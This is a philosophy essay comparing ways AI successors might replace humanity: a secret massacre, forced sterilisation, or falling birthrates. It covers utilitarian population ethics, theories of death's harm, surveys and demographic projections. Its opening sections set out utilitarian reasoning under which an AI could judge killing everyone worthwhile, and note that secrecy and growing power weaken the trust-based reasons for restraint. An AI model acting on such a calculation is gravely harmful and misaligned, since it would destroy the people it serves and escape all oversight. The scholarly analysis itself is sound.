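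One could reply by denying the fourth premise. The Swedish utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about humans stepping down in favour of wiser and happier beings, and he pictures a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. A reader who shares this vision may mind the replacement less. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing people to achieve it, and he may have a gradual and peaceful change in mind. On Knutsson's account, killing seems least objectionable when it prevents something bad, as when a vet puts down an animal in agony or a police officer shoots an attacker. Killing people to make room for happier ones has no such justification. A traditional utilitarian can answer that failing to create the extra happiness is worse than the killing, and the two sides then have little except their intuitions to argue with.

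Other replies concern the second premise, and the most important is about uncertainty. A plan to replace humanity with AI could fail halfway and might leave an empty universe or one full of suffering. Knutsson accepts that a careful and peaceful approach may well be best by utilitarian standards, but he thinks an agent might someday be confident enough in an AI's values for killing to be the better choice. Bostrom's figures suggest that this confidence would have to be very high, since killing that saved 120 years would be the worse choice if it added more than about one chance in eight million of losing everything.

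The same calculation applies to leaving humans alive, because they might start a nuclear war or build a rival AI with worse aims. Uncertainty therefore protects humans only if the AI thinks killing them is riskier than sparing them. If it put the danger from living humans at one in a million and thought killing them was perfectly safe, the calculation would favour killing them.

Utilitarians also appeal to rules. R. M. Hare and others have argued that people usually get better results by following firm moral rules than by calculating each time, because they calculate badly and tend to favour themselves. On this view, a person with the best habits would never consider killing everyone. Knutsson replies that the act would still be right by the utilitarian standard if it had the best results, even if a well-trained person would refuse to do it. The best habits may also differ between people,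 and it could be best for a few leaders to be prepared to kill everyone in exceptional circumstances. The case for calculating is surely strongest when this much is at stake.

A related defence appeals to the value of trust. People pick up subtle signs of one another's character, and someone who is open to killing everybody will find it hard to get their cooperation. Utilitarians therefore have strong practical reasons to compromise and to respect what others want. This also gives an AI that depends on human partners a good reason to be disposed never to turn on them. That reason weakens as the AI becomes more powerful, and it no longer applies once everyone is dead, because no human is left to withdraw their trust.

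Secrecy weakens the argument further. Sidgwick allowed that, for a utilitarian, it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, and he added that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet. The gas that kills everyone in their sleep is about as secret as an act can be. A more speculative argument from Knutsson still applies to it. On this argument, the universe probably contains many agents who reason alike, so an AI that decides to kill has some evidence that similar agents elsewhere are making similar decisions, including ones that damage things it cares about.

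Uncertainty, rules and trust may all give a utilitarian AI reason not to kill in practice, but they don't apply to the matched pair of worlds, where the outcome is fixed in advance. There the utilitarian has to accept the massacre or give up the first premise. Someone who gives up that premise can still hold the total view, which ranks worlds and doesn't judge acts, so a believer in constraints could still accept the third row of the table.

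### Whether AIs could inherit humanity's future

Some of the philosophers who care most about humanity's future use "humanity" in the broad sense that Torres describes. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. If AIs killed off humans and then filled the galaxies with happy lives, they would not necessarily have caused an existential catastrophe in this sense.

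In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) also count as "human" any descendants of at least comparable moral status. They argue that the effects of present actions on the far future matter most. Their estimates of the number of possible future lives range from 10¹⁴, if civilisation stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, to 10⁴⁵, if digital minds spread across the Milky Way. A biological civilisation spread just as widely would have about 10³⁶. On the largest estimates, nearly all the future lives that extinction would prevent are therefore digital.

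They discuss AI takeover separately from extinction, since a takeover might leave a huge population under the rule of a superintelligent AI for as long as civilisation lasted. This population could be almost entirely AI, and they think its welfare would matter. They still want to prevent such a takeover, because the value of the resulting world would depend heavily on the ruling AI's goals, which might be bad. Stipulating that the successors are valuable removes much of that worry.

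The further loss shrinks only to the extent that the successors' lives are good. Counting them as heirs doesn't by itself reduce it, because calling a machine human doesn't make it happier. If the AIs' future were 90% as good as the human one would have been, the missing 10% would come to 5 × 10¹⁵ life-years on Sagan's figures, over 15,000 times the loss from the massacre. Whether the transition was violent or peaceful would therefore make little difference to a comparison between succession and human survival.

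Human extinction may also destroy more than well-being. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes several philosophers who think humanity's survival has additional value. Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as great works of art are. Scheffler thinks there is reason to extend the chain of human generations under conditions in which people can flourish. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard believe that extinction would wrong people in the past who made sacrifices for future generations. AI successors might make some of those sacrifices worthwhile, if the people who made them cared more about civilisation than about their own descendants. It is much harder to see how AIs could restore the value Frick has in mind, because a better work of art doesn't replace one that has been destroyed.

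Fanciullo argues that all such views face a problem when additional value conflicts with well-being. He imagines a human future in which every life is just barely not worth living, then changes the lives one at a time until each is just barely worth living. Some of the intermediate futures still contain more bad lives than good ones. If humanity's additional value makes any of these futures better than extinction, it makes up for lives that are bad on the whole. A defender could deny that the value counts in such cases, but Fanciullo thinks any such cutoff would be arbitrary. He concludes that only the well-being of future lives gives a reason to prevent extinction. If he is right, and the successors' lives are good enough, they could make up for all of the further loss.

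We can compare the killing world with the dwindling world without choosing between the further-loss view and the equivalence view, because humans are gone from both worlds and any further loss is the same. If the worlds also go on identically after 2400, they differ only in the transition. Anyone who shares Frick's or Scheffler's view can add that humanity lasts up to three centuries longer in the dwindling world.

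The transition makes little difference to the total value of either world, so it determines which one is better only if their futures are almost equally good. On Sagan's figures, if the AIs in the world with the violent takeover were 0.001% better off than those in the peaceful one over the following ten million years, they would gain 500 billion life-years, more than the killing of eight billion people took away.

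This result depends on weighing present and future lives equally. Floris (2026) argues that people in the distant future have less stringent rights than people alive now, other things being equal. If this only gave present lives more weight in the sum, each would have to count about 156,000 times as much as a future life for the massacre to weigh as much as Sagan's future. But rights don't usually work as weights. The AIs can act wrongly by violating people's right not to be killed, even if present lives get no extra weight. Neither score changes, though, unless wrongdoing itself can lower a score.

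## Killing people compared with not creating new ones

On the total view, the years a murder victim loses and the years an unconceived child would have lived are the same kind of loss. Most people see a great difference between them. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Killing deprives someone of a future.
2. A person who is never conceived loses nothing, because there is no such person.
3. So killing has a victim, and not procreating has none.

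If this is right, the killing in 2050 had eight billion victims, and the children who were never conceived were not victims of the dwindling. But the argument doesn't rule out victims among the people who lived through the dwindling, for example if someone forced childlessness on them.

### Whether death harms the person who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus said that death is nothing to us. Handfield, in *A good exit*, thinks Epicurus was struck by the fact that we are not around to experience our own deaths. If Epicurus was right, a gas that kills everyone in their sleep harms nobody. A virus that secretly sterilises everyone would be more harmful, because infertile people live on to grieve for the children they wanted. Few people would accept that ranking. An Epicurean can still condemn the gas by appealing to a constraint against killing, but then has to explain why killing is wrong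 if it does its victims no harm.

The usual reply to Epicurus is the deprivation account, whose best-known modern defence is Nagel's *Death* (1970). On this account, death is bad for you if the life it cuts off would have been good, whether or not you ever notice the loss. *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?* (Leak, 2026) describes the method as comparing how good the rest of someone's life would be from a given moment with being dead, which has a value of zero. If the remaining life is worth 100 units, death at that moment is 100 units worse for the person than living on, and if it is worth minus 100, death is 100 units better.

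Nagel acknowledged that this leaves awkward questions about whether something can be bad for people who don't mind it, when the harm happens if the victim no longer exists, and why nobody mourns the years before they were born. The deprivation account has a fair answer to the question about timing, because it compares a longer whole life with a shorter one, and the shorter one can be worse even if the victim is no longer there.

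Everyone in the dwindling world dies too. Handfield suggests that a death harms you only if you could have lived and died in some better way, so the last human, who died of old age, may have lost nothing. (If AI doctors could have given that person another good century and chose not to, the death would be a deprivation after all.)

The account also makes the harm of killing depend on how well the victim's life would have gone. Leak uses this against Benatar, who thinks that even the best lives are very poor but that death is still usually bad for us. Someone who has one nice meal a week and spends the rest of the time walking on hot coals would lose the meals by dying, but would hardly be worse off overall. If ordinary lives are as bad as Benatar believes, death benefits most people. Benatar also says that death is bad because it annihilates the person, but Leak doesn't think this saves his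 position. So anyone who welcomes extinction because life is miserable will struggle to object to a massacre on the grounds of what the victims lose, though they can still say that the killers did wrong. The first step of the argument still holds for anyone who thinks most lives are worth continuing.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) is the best-known defence of the claim that people who are never conceived lose nothing. Narveson was answering a common objection to utilitarianism, that the theory obliges us to have as many happy children as possible.

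If the name in "Hiram Jones ought to be born" refers to somebody, then he is born at some time and there is nothing left to decide. If it refers to nobody, the sentence isn't about anyone. Nor can being born make a child happier, since there was no earlier, less happy child to compare with. Narveson illustrates the point with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of Fervians is about to rise. A city of extremely happy Martians is joining the country. The average does go up, but no existing Fervian is any happier, and they would be right to feel cheated.

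He then argues that if we have a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we break it only if there is someone we fail to make as happy as we could. A childless couple doesn't break it, because there is no child they have failed. Similarly, we have a duty to keep promises but not to make as many as we can. But the couple would break a duty by having a child they knew would be miserable, because someone would then suffer on their account.

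Decades later, Narveson had given up utilitarianism but kept this conclusion, which he described as the difference between "making people happy" and "making happy people". He wrote that you can't confer life on anyone, because before they exist there is no one to confer it on.

By this reasoning, couples who don't want children do nothing wrong. It also supports the view of the utilitarian in Bostrom's example that creating new AIs could not make up for a massacre.

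The weak point of Narveson's argument is that its duties all concern how we treat whoever exists. A total utilitarian believes we have a duty to bring about as much happiness as possible, and a childless couple might well break that duty.

### A worse world with nobody to complain

Narveson quotes a challenge from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. Smart imagined one universe with a million happy beings and another with two million who are just as happy. He couldn't help preferring the second, though he admitted that he didn't know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson replies that there is nothing to argue about, because how large a population you prefer is a matter of taste, as long as the extra people don't affect how happy the others are.

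Someone who shares Smart's preference can accept the whole argument from victims and still think the world with fewer happy lives is worse. The argument shows who has a complaint, but on the total view that doesn't settle which world is better.

Suppose a couple decide against having a child who would have lived 80 good years. On the total view, leaving aside the effects on everybody else, their decision is twice as great a loss as the murder of a stranger with 40 good years left. Many people can't believe this ranking, and adding a constraint against murder doesn't change it.

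The alternatives have problems too. Handfield sorts theories about populations into optimistic ones, on which extra happy lives make the world better, pessimistic ones, on which typical extra lives make it worse, and indifferent ones, on which two populations of different people are equal or can't be compared. Total utilitarianism is optimistic, and it implies that for any large population with excellent lives, some vastly larger population with barely tolerable lives would be better. Indifferent theories avoid this, but they imply that we do nothing wrong if we carelessly bring about future people whose lives are much worse than those of the different people we could have had instead. Handfield thinks our intuitions on the subject are inconsistent, and that any coherent theory must therefore give up something attractive.

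A loss that harms no one may be a loss of something other than happiness. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, compares humanity to a forest. Every tree eventually dies, and if nobody plants new ones the forest disappears, though nobody has felled a tree. People who value the forest have a reason to plant that doesn't depend on the interests of unplanted trees. Whether AIs could carry on humanity depends on what made it valuable. Finneron-Burns points out that if humanity is a set of abilities and achievements, such as reasoning, art and science, it could continue without any humans.

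### Who could object to extinction

In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns defends the argument from victims differently, as a contractualist. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, and the only objections that count against a rule are those that particular people could raise on their own behalf.

She considers four reasons for thinking human extinction wrong:

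- it would prevent millions of people from being born;
- it would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation;
- it would cause existing people pain or death;
- it would cause them psychological trauma.

Under contractualism, only the pain, death and trauma of existing people count as reasons against extinction. People who never exist have no standpoint from which to object, and a civilisation isn't a person. An extinction that harmed no living person's interests would therefore wrong nobody, however much value it removed from the universe.

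If the loss of civilisation is not an admissible objection to human extinction, then, oddly, AIs who keep civilisation going do not remove any objection to extinction. On this view, killing everyone is equally wrong whether or not valuable successors follow, and dying out peacefully is permissible either way. Successors could matter only by comforting the people who are dying out.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, even dwindling through voluntary childlessness might wrong the people who are never born. But a possible AI with a good life ahead of it seems to have as much of a claim as a possible child, so the reply that makes human extinction harder to excuse might also strengthen the case for creating AI successors.

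### What death takes from someone who had a life

Nagel's puzzle about the years before birth compares a life that ends ten years early with one that begins ten years late. Both lose the same number of years, yet the early death seems worse. In *Almost Over*, F. M. Kamm argues that the deprivation account misses what she calls "insult factors". Death happens to a person who already exists. It destroys them, takes away a life they had, brings them down from a good condition, and ends all hope of a good future. None of this happens to someone who is never conceived.

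Her idea explains why killing can be terrible even when the victim had little time left. On the deprivation account, a person killed with a week to live loses only that week, but the killer still takes a life that belonged to the victim.

Kamm's idea explains less about the two worlds of 2400. Insult factors accompany natural deaths as well, so everyone in the dwindling world suffers them too, and that world has more people. The idea distinguishes killing a person from not creating one. To distinguish an early death from a late one, we still need to consider the lost years, or at least the thought that death is a greater decline for a healthy thirty-year-old than for someone whose strength has already gone.

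Kamm also thinks it is worse to die at 20 than at 50 even if both people lose ten good years, because the older person will have had more good years. Cholbi (2022), in *Review, F.M. Kamm, Almost Over*, suspects that a deprivation theorist could accept this, since how good your life has been can count towards how good it is overall. Another reviewer of *Almost Over* makes much the same reply, but thinks Kamm's idea about insult has some merit. In his simpler version, death is bad only for persons, because it takes future goods that they already want. That seems to exclude newborn babies from a massacre's victims, which is a serious objection to his version.

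Kamm then asks what these ideas imply about the death of humanity. One of her characters, Limbo Man, dreads ceasing to exist so much that he would rather spend a century in a coma before living his last year than live it now. Somebody might feel the same about humanity and want its end postponed even if that added no good years. The reviewer sees no reason to share Limbo Man's preference and finds Kamm's few pages on extinction too flimsy to be of real value.

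### Forced sterilisation

The sterilising virus shows a gap in the argument from victims. Nobody dies early, and if Narveson is right, the children who never come into existence lose nothing. The argument therefore seems to treat the virus like a world of couples who prefer not to have children. That can't be right, because somebody has tampered with the bodies of eight billion people and taken away one of the things many of them wanted most.

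The repair is to identify the possible victims more carefully. Although not having children has no victims among the unconceived, preventing other people from having children wrongs those people. Kamm's insult factors concern death, but one also applies here, because the virus takes away something its victims already had. Handfield reports that the philosopher James Lenman likens our dismay at the thought of imminent extinction to discovering, after planning a family, that you can't have one. The virus's victims would learn at the same time that they can't have children and that extinction is imminent.

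Some people would lose more than others. A couple trying for a baby would lose a great deal. Someone who never wanted children might lose almost nothing, though they could still resent what was done to them, and a woman of 70 would lose the hope of more grandchildren. A contractualist can easily explain what is wrong in each case, because any of these people could reject a rule that lets strangers secretly interfere with their bodies. They could still object if the virus spared a fifth of humanity and the population recovered, so this wrong doesn't depend on extinction.

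Forced sterilisation is therefore a grave wrong against nearly everyone alive, as killing them with the gas would be, but it harms each victim much less. Most people would rather be infertile than dead, and the virus leaves them the decades of life that the gas would have taken. Someone who judged the routes only by lives cut short would miss this wrong entirely.

A plain count of deaths does even worse. Ignoring babies already on the way, the gas and the virus both lead to eight billion human deaths after 2050, because everyone alive eventually dies. If another six billion people are born during a voluntary decline, it leads to 14 billion deaths, even though it is the gentlest of the three routes. Counting only early deaths correctly ranks the gas as the worst, with eight billion, but gives zero for both the virus and the voluntary decline. To distinguish the virus from the voluntary decline,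 we have to ask what happened to living people against their will.

### How the public judges extinction without killing

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested ordinary people's judgements about extinction by killing and by sterilisation. They began with 183 Americans, 78% of whom said human extinction would be bad. The same people were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, so their answers fit neither Smart's view nor Narveson's.

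The main experiments used a version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two nuclear wars. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more believable. Most people ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst. Those who did then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. Participants who chose the second difference counted as finding extinction "uniquely bad", since the step from 80% to 100% kills fewer people than the first but is the only one that ends humanity's future.

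Other participants saw one of four altered versions. The catastrophe killed zebras in one and left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children in another. The third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and the fourth described a wonderful, very long future for humanity if it survived. Schubert and colleagues ran all five versions with 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. They ran only the original and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who regard reducing existential risk as the most important cause. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

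| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23.47% | 18.75% | 36.92% | 85.71% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44.34% | 34.59% | not run | not run |
| Catastrophe sterilises people | 46.63% | 28.75% | not run | not run |
| Kills people, with a reminder of the long term | 50.25% | 39.45% | not run | not run |
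| Kills people, with a utopian future for survivors | 76.74% | 66.88% | 76.83% | 94.59% |

When the catastrophe killed people, roughly four in five members of the public cared more about the first 80% of deaths than about the end of humanity. When it sterilised them, the British share who found extinction uniquely bad almost doubled. The American share rose by only ten points, just missing the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Across both samples, 39% found extinction uniquely bad when the catastrophe sterilised people and 22% when it killed them, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

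The measure compares two steps within the same method, so this result doesn't show that people think sterilisation is worse than killing. Suppose someone gives one point of badness for each percent of people killed, a fifth of a point for each percent sterilised, and 30 points for the loss of humanity's future. Killing 80% scores 80 and killing everyone scores 130, so the first step (80 points) is bigger than the last (50). Sterilising 80% scores 16 and sterilising everyone scores 50, so the last step (34) is bigger than the first (16). This person finds extinction uniquely bad only in the sterilisation version, yet thinks killing everyone is far worse than sterilising everyone. That fits the researchers' explanation that horror at the immediate deaths distracts people from the lost future.

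No participant compared killing with sterilisation directly, since each saw only one version. Nobody in the vignettes caused the catastrophe, so the answers don't measure judgements of wrongdoing, and no successors replaced humanity in any of them. Schubert, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a summary for Oxford's practical ethics blog, calls the judgements relatively unstable and thinks one reason is that most people haven't thought much about the question. In Britain, adding a few sentences about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

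More recent surveys ask about AI, but mostly about threats and jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals with that worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 44%. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked about AI replacing doctors and teachers rather than humanity. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and the American public about machines with experiences, including what would earn them moral consideration. In a Blue Rose Research poll of just over 2,000 Americans, reported in Teslo's *Building an unpopular world* (2026), respondents did not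 find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia attractive.

People who fear that AI will end humanity could hold almost any view about how much it matters how that happens. A direct test would ask people to rank several scenarios that end with the same happy AIs but get there by massacre, by secret sterilisation, or by people choosing to have small families. Researchers could then make the AIs happier in the massacre scenario. Anyone who cared only about victims would not change their ranking.

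## Dwindling through falling birthrates

If everyone stopped having children tomorrow, the last human would die in about 120 years, because hardly anyone lives longer than that. After 65 years the youngest person would be 65, and nobody of ordinary working age would be left.

Smaller families would take much longer to empty the world. Women need to average about 2.1 children to keep a population steady. The extra 0.1 makes up for girls who die young and for the slight surplus of boys at birth. If women average one child instead, each generation is 1 ÷ 2.1, or about 48%, of the size of the one before. Eight billion people become 3.8 billion, then 1.8 billion. After *n* generations the population is 8 billion × (1 ÷ 2.1)ⁿ, which first drops below 1,000 when *n* is 22. At 30 years to a generation, that takes about 660 years.

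Small differences in family size change the timetable enormously.

| Average children per woman | Each generation as a share of the last | Generations until 8 billion fall below 1,000 | Rough number of years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 33% | 15 | 450 |
| 1 | 48% | 22 | 650 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 48 | 1,400 |
| 1.75 | 83% | 88 | 2,600 |
| 2 | 95% | 326 | 9,800 |

Some real populations already match the top row. Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov (2013), in *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, point to sizeable groups in which most people want about one child and women average as few as 0.6 to 0.8. But for the last human in the matched pair's dwindling world to die around 2350, the population has to fall below 1,000 in about seven generations. That requires an average of 0.2 children per woman, so most people would have to have no children.

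### Where birthrates stand now

The world is far from one child per woman. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an average of 2.3, down from 3.3 in 1990, with more than half of all countries already below 2.1. The population will still grow for decades because so many people are young and have yet to start families. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

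Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick estimate in *Terra Incognita* (2026) that humanity probably fell below replacement fertility in 2026, which had never happened before, even during wars and pandemics. Much of the fall has been among poorer and less educated women, whose larger families demographers had counted on to keep the average up. 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026) reported that their model has world population peaking at nine billion in 2056, and that they estimate world fertility at about 2.2 births per woman or lower. A rate of 2.2 can be below replacement because more children die in poor countries, which raises the world's replacement rate slightly above 2.1.

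Few population projections go past 2100. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes a set that does, by Samir KC, a researcher at the institute. In the central scenario, fertility settles at 1.75 children per woman and the population falls to 4.2 billion by 2300, 58% below its level in 2100. The other scenarios range from about one billion people to more than 15 billion. Two centuries of below-replacement fertility worldwide could therefore still leave about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s.

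Low fertility could still harm humanity's prospects. *With a Whimper* (Spears and Geruso, 2023) argues that birthrates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster and further than most people realise, and that a small population could succumb to a threat that a larger one would survive. A long decline might therefore end in a plague or famine that killed the last people early, which would no longer be a pure case of dwindling.

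AI companions could speed up the decline if they replaced partners or the wish for children. They can't have caused most of the fall so far, because the world average fell by one child per woman between 1990 and 2024, and convincing artificial partners only arrived at the end of that period. Even a modest effect could matter, though. If one woman in ten gave up having children because of an AI partner and everyone else had as many as before, an average of 2.3 would become about 2.07, enough to turn slow population growth into slow decline. The effect would be hard to measure, because people who are unlikely to have children anyway may also be the most likely to want an AI companion. A lower birthrate among users therefore wouldn't show that the companions had caused it.

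Longer lives delay extinction from low birthrates but don't prevent it. If everyone lived to 160 instead of 80 and families stayed the same size, the last human would die about 80 years later. The UN forecasts a much smaller increase in life expectancy, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054.

If ageing were cured, humanity could take tens of thousands of years to dwindle away. Even if nobody had any more children, and everyone's yearly risk of death stayed at one in 2,000, roughly that of a young adult in a safe country, the last of eight billion people would die after more than 40,000 years.

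### Why the decline may never finish

All of these calculations treat humanity as one population with one average birthrate, but some people want many children, and their children often grow up to want the same.

If 99% of eight billion people have one child per woman and the remaining 1% have three, the minority grows by 43% each generation while the majority halves.

| Generation | One-child majority | Three-child minority | Total |
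|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.92 billion | 80 million | 8 billion |
| 2 | 1.8 billion | 163 million | 1.96 billion |
| 4 | 407 million | 333 million | 740 million |
| 5 | 194 million | 476 million | 670 million |
| 7 | 44 million | 971 million | 1.02 billion |
| 10 | 5 million | 2.83 billion | 2.84 billion |
| 13 | 0.5 million | 8.26 billion | 8.26 billion |

The population falls to a low of about 670 million and is back above eight billion after 13 generations, or about 390 years. Even if the minority started as a single community of 1,000 people with three children per woman, it would number about 2.6 million after 22 generations, by which time the one-child majority would have fallen below 1,000.

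The calculation assumes that the minority's children stay in the group. With three children per woman, at least 70% of each generation must stay and have equally large families, or the group shrinks. If half left and adopted the majority's habits, the minority would also dwindle, but more slowly than the majority. Recent history gives some reason to expect such a decline. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found no country where fertility had clearly stabilised. It was still trending downward in 219 countries and territories, among rich and poor people and across religious backgrounds.

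But national averages would hide a small group whose birthrate stayed high. In the example, the average starts at 1.02 children per woman and is still only 1.17 two generations later, so for some sixty years a demographer looking at the average would see no sign of recovery. Fertility might also recover without such a group, if people in a shrinking world changed their minds about having children. According to *Long-term population projections* (2024), earlier projections had not quantified a rebound from low fertility to replacement level.

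Complete dwindling by free choice therefore requires near-unanimity in every generation. Without it, somebody would have to put pressure on the people who still wanted children, by law, by sterilisation or by making family life unaffordable. AIs might instead try to persuade them, which also raises questions about consent. The pressure might come late, long after everyone had grown used to thinking of the transition as peaceful. If successors took over the land that humans left empty, a minority growing by 43% a generation would eventually want some of it back.

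### Shiller's argument for replacing ourselves

Few people who have small families intend to end humanity. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that we should do so deliberately.

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, the capacity for happiness and the ability to form relationships.
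2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the flaws that evolution gave us, such as ageing, cruelty, arbitrary prejudice and desires that nobody could satisfy.
3. If a modest sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we ought to make it, even when it changes who those generations turn out to be.
4. Resources are finite, and the effort, land, energy and raw materials that support human lives could do more good supporting artificial ones.
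5. So once we can design beings whose lives are significantly better than ours, and who use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two claims. Valuable successors have good lives by stipulation, so most of the dispute here is about the third claim, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle.

Shiller supports this by comparing it to a principle most people already accept, that we shouldn't make ourselves better off when future generations would lose far more than we gain. For example, it would be wrong to keep heating the planet for our own economic gain. But climate policy also affects which people meet and when they have children, so most of the people who would suffer in the hotter world would never have existed without the policy that heated it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say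 that the policy made them worse off. Shiller thinks that if heating the planet is still wrong, the reason must be that it leads to less well-being than we could have brought about, which is also true of failing to create happier successors.

One could reply that damaging the future worsens the course it was on, while declining to improve it leaves that course unchanged. Shiller answers that when the whole shape of the future depends on our choice, there may be no course it was already on. He adds that most large policies both help and harm the distant future, so if only the harms counted, we could hardly ever act.

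Narveson would reject the third claim, because he thinks nobody is worse off if we never create the happier beings. Shiller describes the view that we owe future generations little as extreme and held by few. That doesn't quite answer Narveson, who thinks we do owe it to future people not to create them if they will be miserable.

Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", and he leaves open whether humanity would do anything wrong by refusing. He doesn't defend replacing people against their wishes or ask anybody to commit suicide. He allows that a right to reproductive autonomy may make it permissible for people to have natural children if they want them. Humans could disappear by having artificial children instead of biological ones, or by each generation being much smaller than the last.

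These restrictions fit awkwardly with the word "extinction". If everyone remains free to have children, a small minority of enthusiastic parents could keep humanity going. Within those limits, Shiller's argument supports a world with far fewer humans, but it can't ensure one with none. He comes close to accepting this when he says that we could keep "a token number of human beings" in small communities for the sake of diversity. In a footnote, he finds it about equally plausible that we should eradicate all animal life to free resources for artificial beings. Animals can't consent or refuse, so the limits that protect humans wouldn't protect them.

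### Objections to the argument

Shiller considers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes human lives better, because success means little without difficulty and the risk of failure. He grants this, but says that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections were good for them, including mortality or bad luck in love. He adds that nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given humans exactly the right amount of misery.

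Shiller expects it to be easier to replace humans with beings built from scratch to live good lives than to improve humans, whose bodies were never designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need food and a great deal of space, so more efficient beings could still get more well-being out of the same planet.

Finally, humans might be worth keeping because they add to the world's variety. Shiller replies that artificial beings could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that successors who needed less land could return much of the Earth to nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create people with worse lives to make the world more diverse. This last reply is a strong objection to creating humans for the sake of variety, but a weaker one to parents having a child they want for its own sake and expect to be happy.

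Shiller recognises that some readers will take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. If the successors really are valuable, the most vulnerable assumption may be the fourth, that humans and successors compete for the same resources. If the machines move to orbit, as Moravec imagined, they would gain almost nothing from humanity's disappearance, and even a small harm to humans might outweigh that gain.

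Other critics object to what the argument demands of parents. Shiller compares his position with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which tells people to have whichever of their possible children would have the best expected life. In *Why Should We Build Artificial People?*, Balistreri (2024) considers a version of this principle that would require everyone to prefer an artificial child, and finds it too demanding because it ignores what parents want. Many people care about a genetic tie, and parents who feel they have sacrificed their own wishes may look after a child less well. Balistreri also discusses an alternative, the principle of parental responsibility, which requires only that parents make sure their child will have a good life. Parents can meet that standard with a human child even if an artificial one would be happier.

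The alternative protects human reproduction less than it seems to. Balistreri worries that as artificial people take over the best jobs and the important decisions, humans might become so marginal that their children could no longer expect a satisfying life. Responsible parents would then have reason to stop having human children, even if no one forbade them to have any. Balistreri considers reserves or settlements on other planets where humans could live without intelligent machines, but thinks such isolation might have serious drawbacks of its own.

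### The burdens on the last people

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only when it requires comparatively little sacrifice from us. Shiller's argument therefore depends on how bad it would be to belong to the last generation.

Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox* (2018) notes Benatar's concession that the "final people" will "suffer much" unless the end comes quickly. He responds with the idea of "phased extinction", in which humanity shrinks in stages so that fewer people have to live through the end. Although he counts every birth as a harm, he thinks creating some new people for this purpose might still be justified.

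This trade could involve billions of people. If births stop at once, eight billion people grow old with nobody younger to look after them. If women have one child each, fewer than 1,000 people are left after 22 generations, but about 7.3 billion people are born along the way, and Benatar thinks coming into existence harms all of them. They would also bear a heavy burden in supporting older people, since a one-child population with a stable age structure has only about three people aged 20 to 65 for every two who are older.

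A Quillette article criticizes Benatar for presenting the last people as a uniform group, when people around the world have very unequal access to the essentials of life. This inequality would matter in an AI succession too. If robots did the farming and nursing, they might do it first and best in rich countries, and the last people elsewhere might have neither children nor machines to help them. If everyone had good AI care, however, there would be much less reason to reduce births gradually, and on Benatar's reasoning it would be better to stop having children sooner.

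Machines can grow food for the last people, but they may not be able to keep them motivated. In his lecture *The Afterlife*, whose title refers to the continued life of other people after one's own death, Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine that we will live a normal lifespan but that a disaster will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks we would then see less reason to pursue many of our projects, care less how they went, and perhaps stop believing that they were worthwhile. Cancer research is especially vulnerable, because a cure may be far off and most of its value lies in helping people over a long period. Yet cancer researchers now work happily knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

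In that story, everyone we love who is still alive dies suddenly. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old. No one dies early, so it is a clean case of dwindling, though not by choice. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture handout (2019) summarises the passage Scheffler quotes, in which people lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex, art and nature.

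James's novel can only suggest how people might react, and it combines several causes of despair. Her characters did not choose infertility, they hoard goods because no younger people will look after them, and they face their own deaths at about the same time as humanity's. It is hard to tell which of these their despair is about. People who had agreed to be the last generation, and had machines to care for them, might take it much better.

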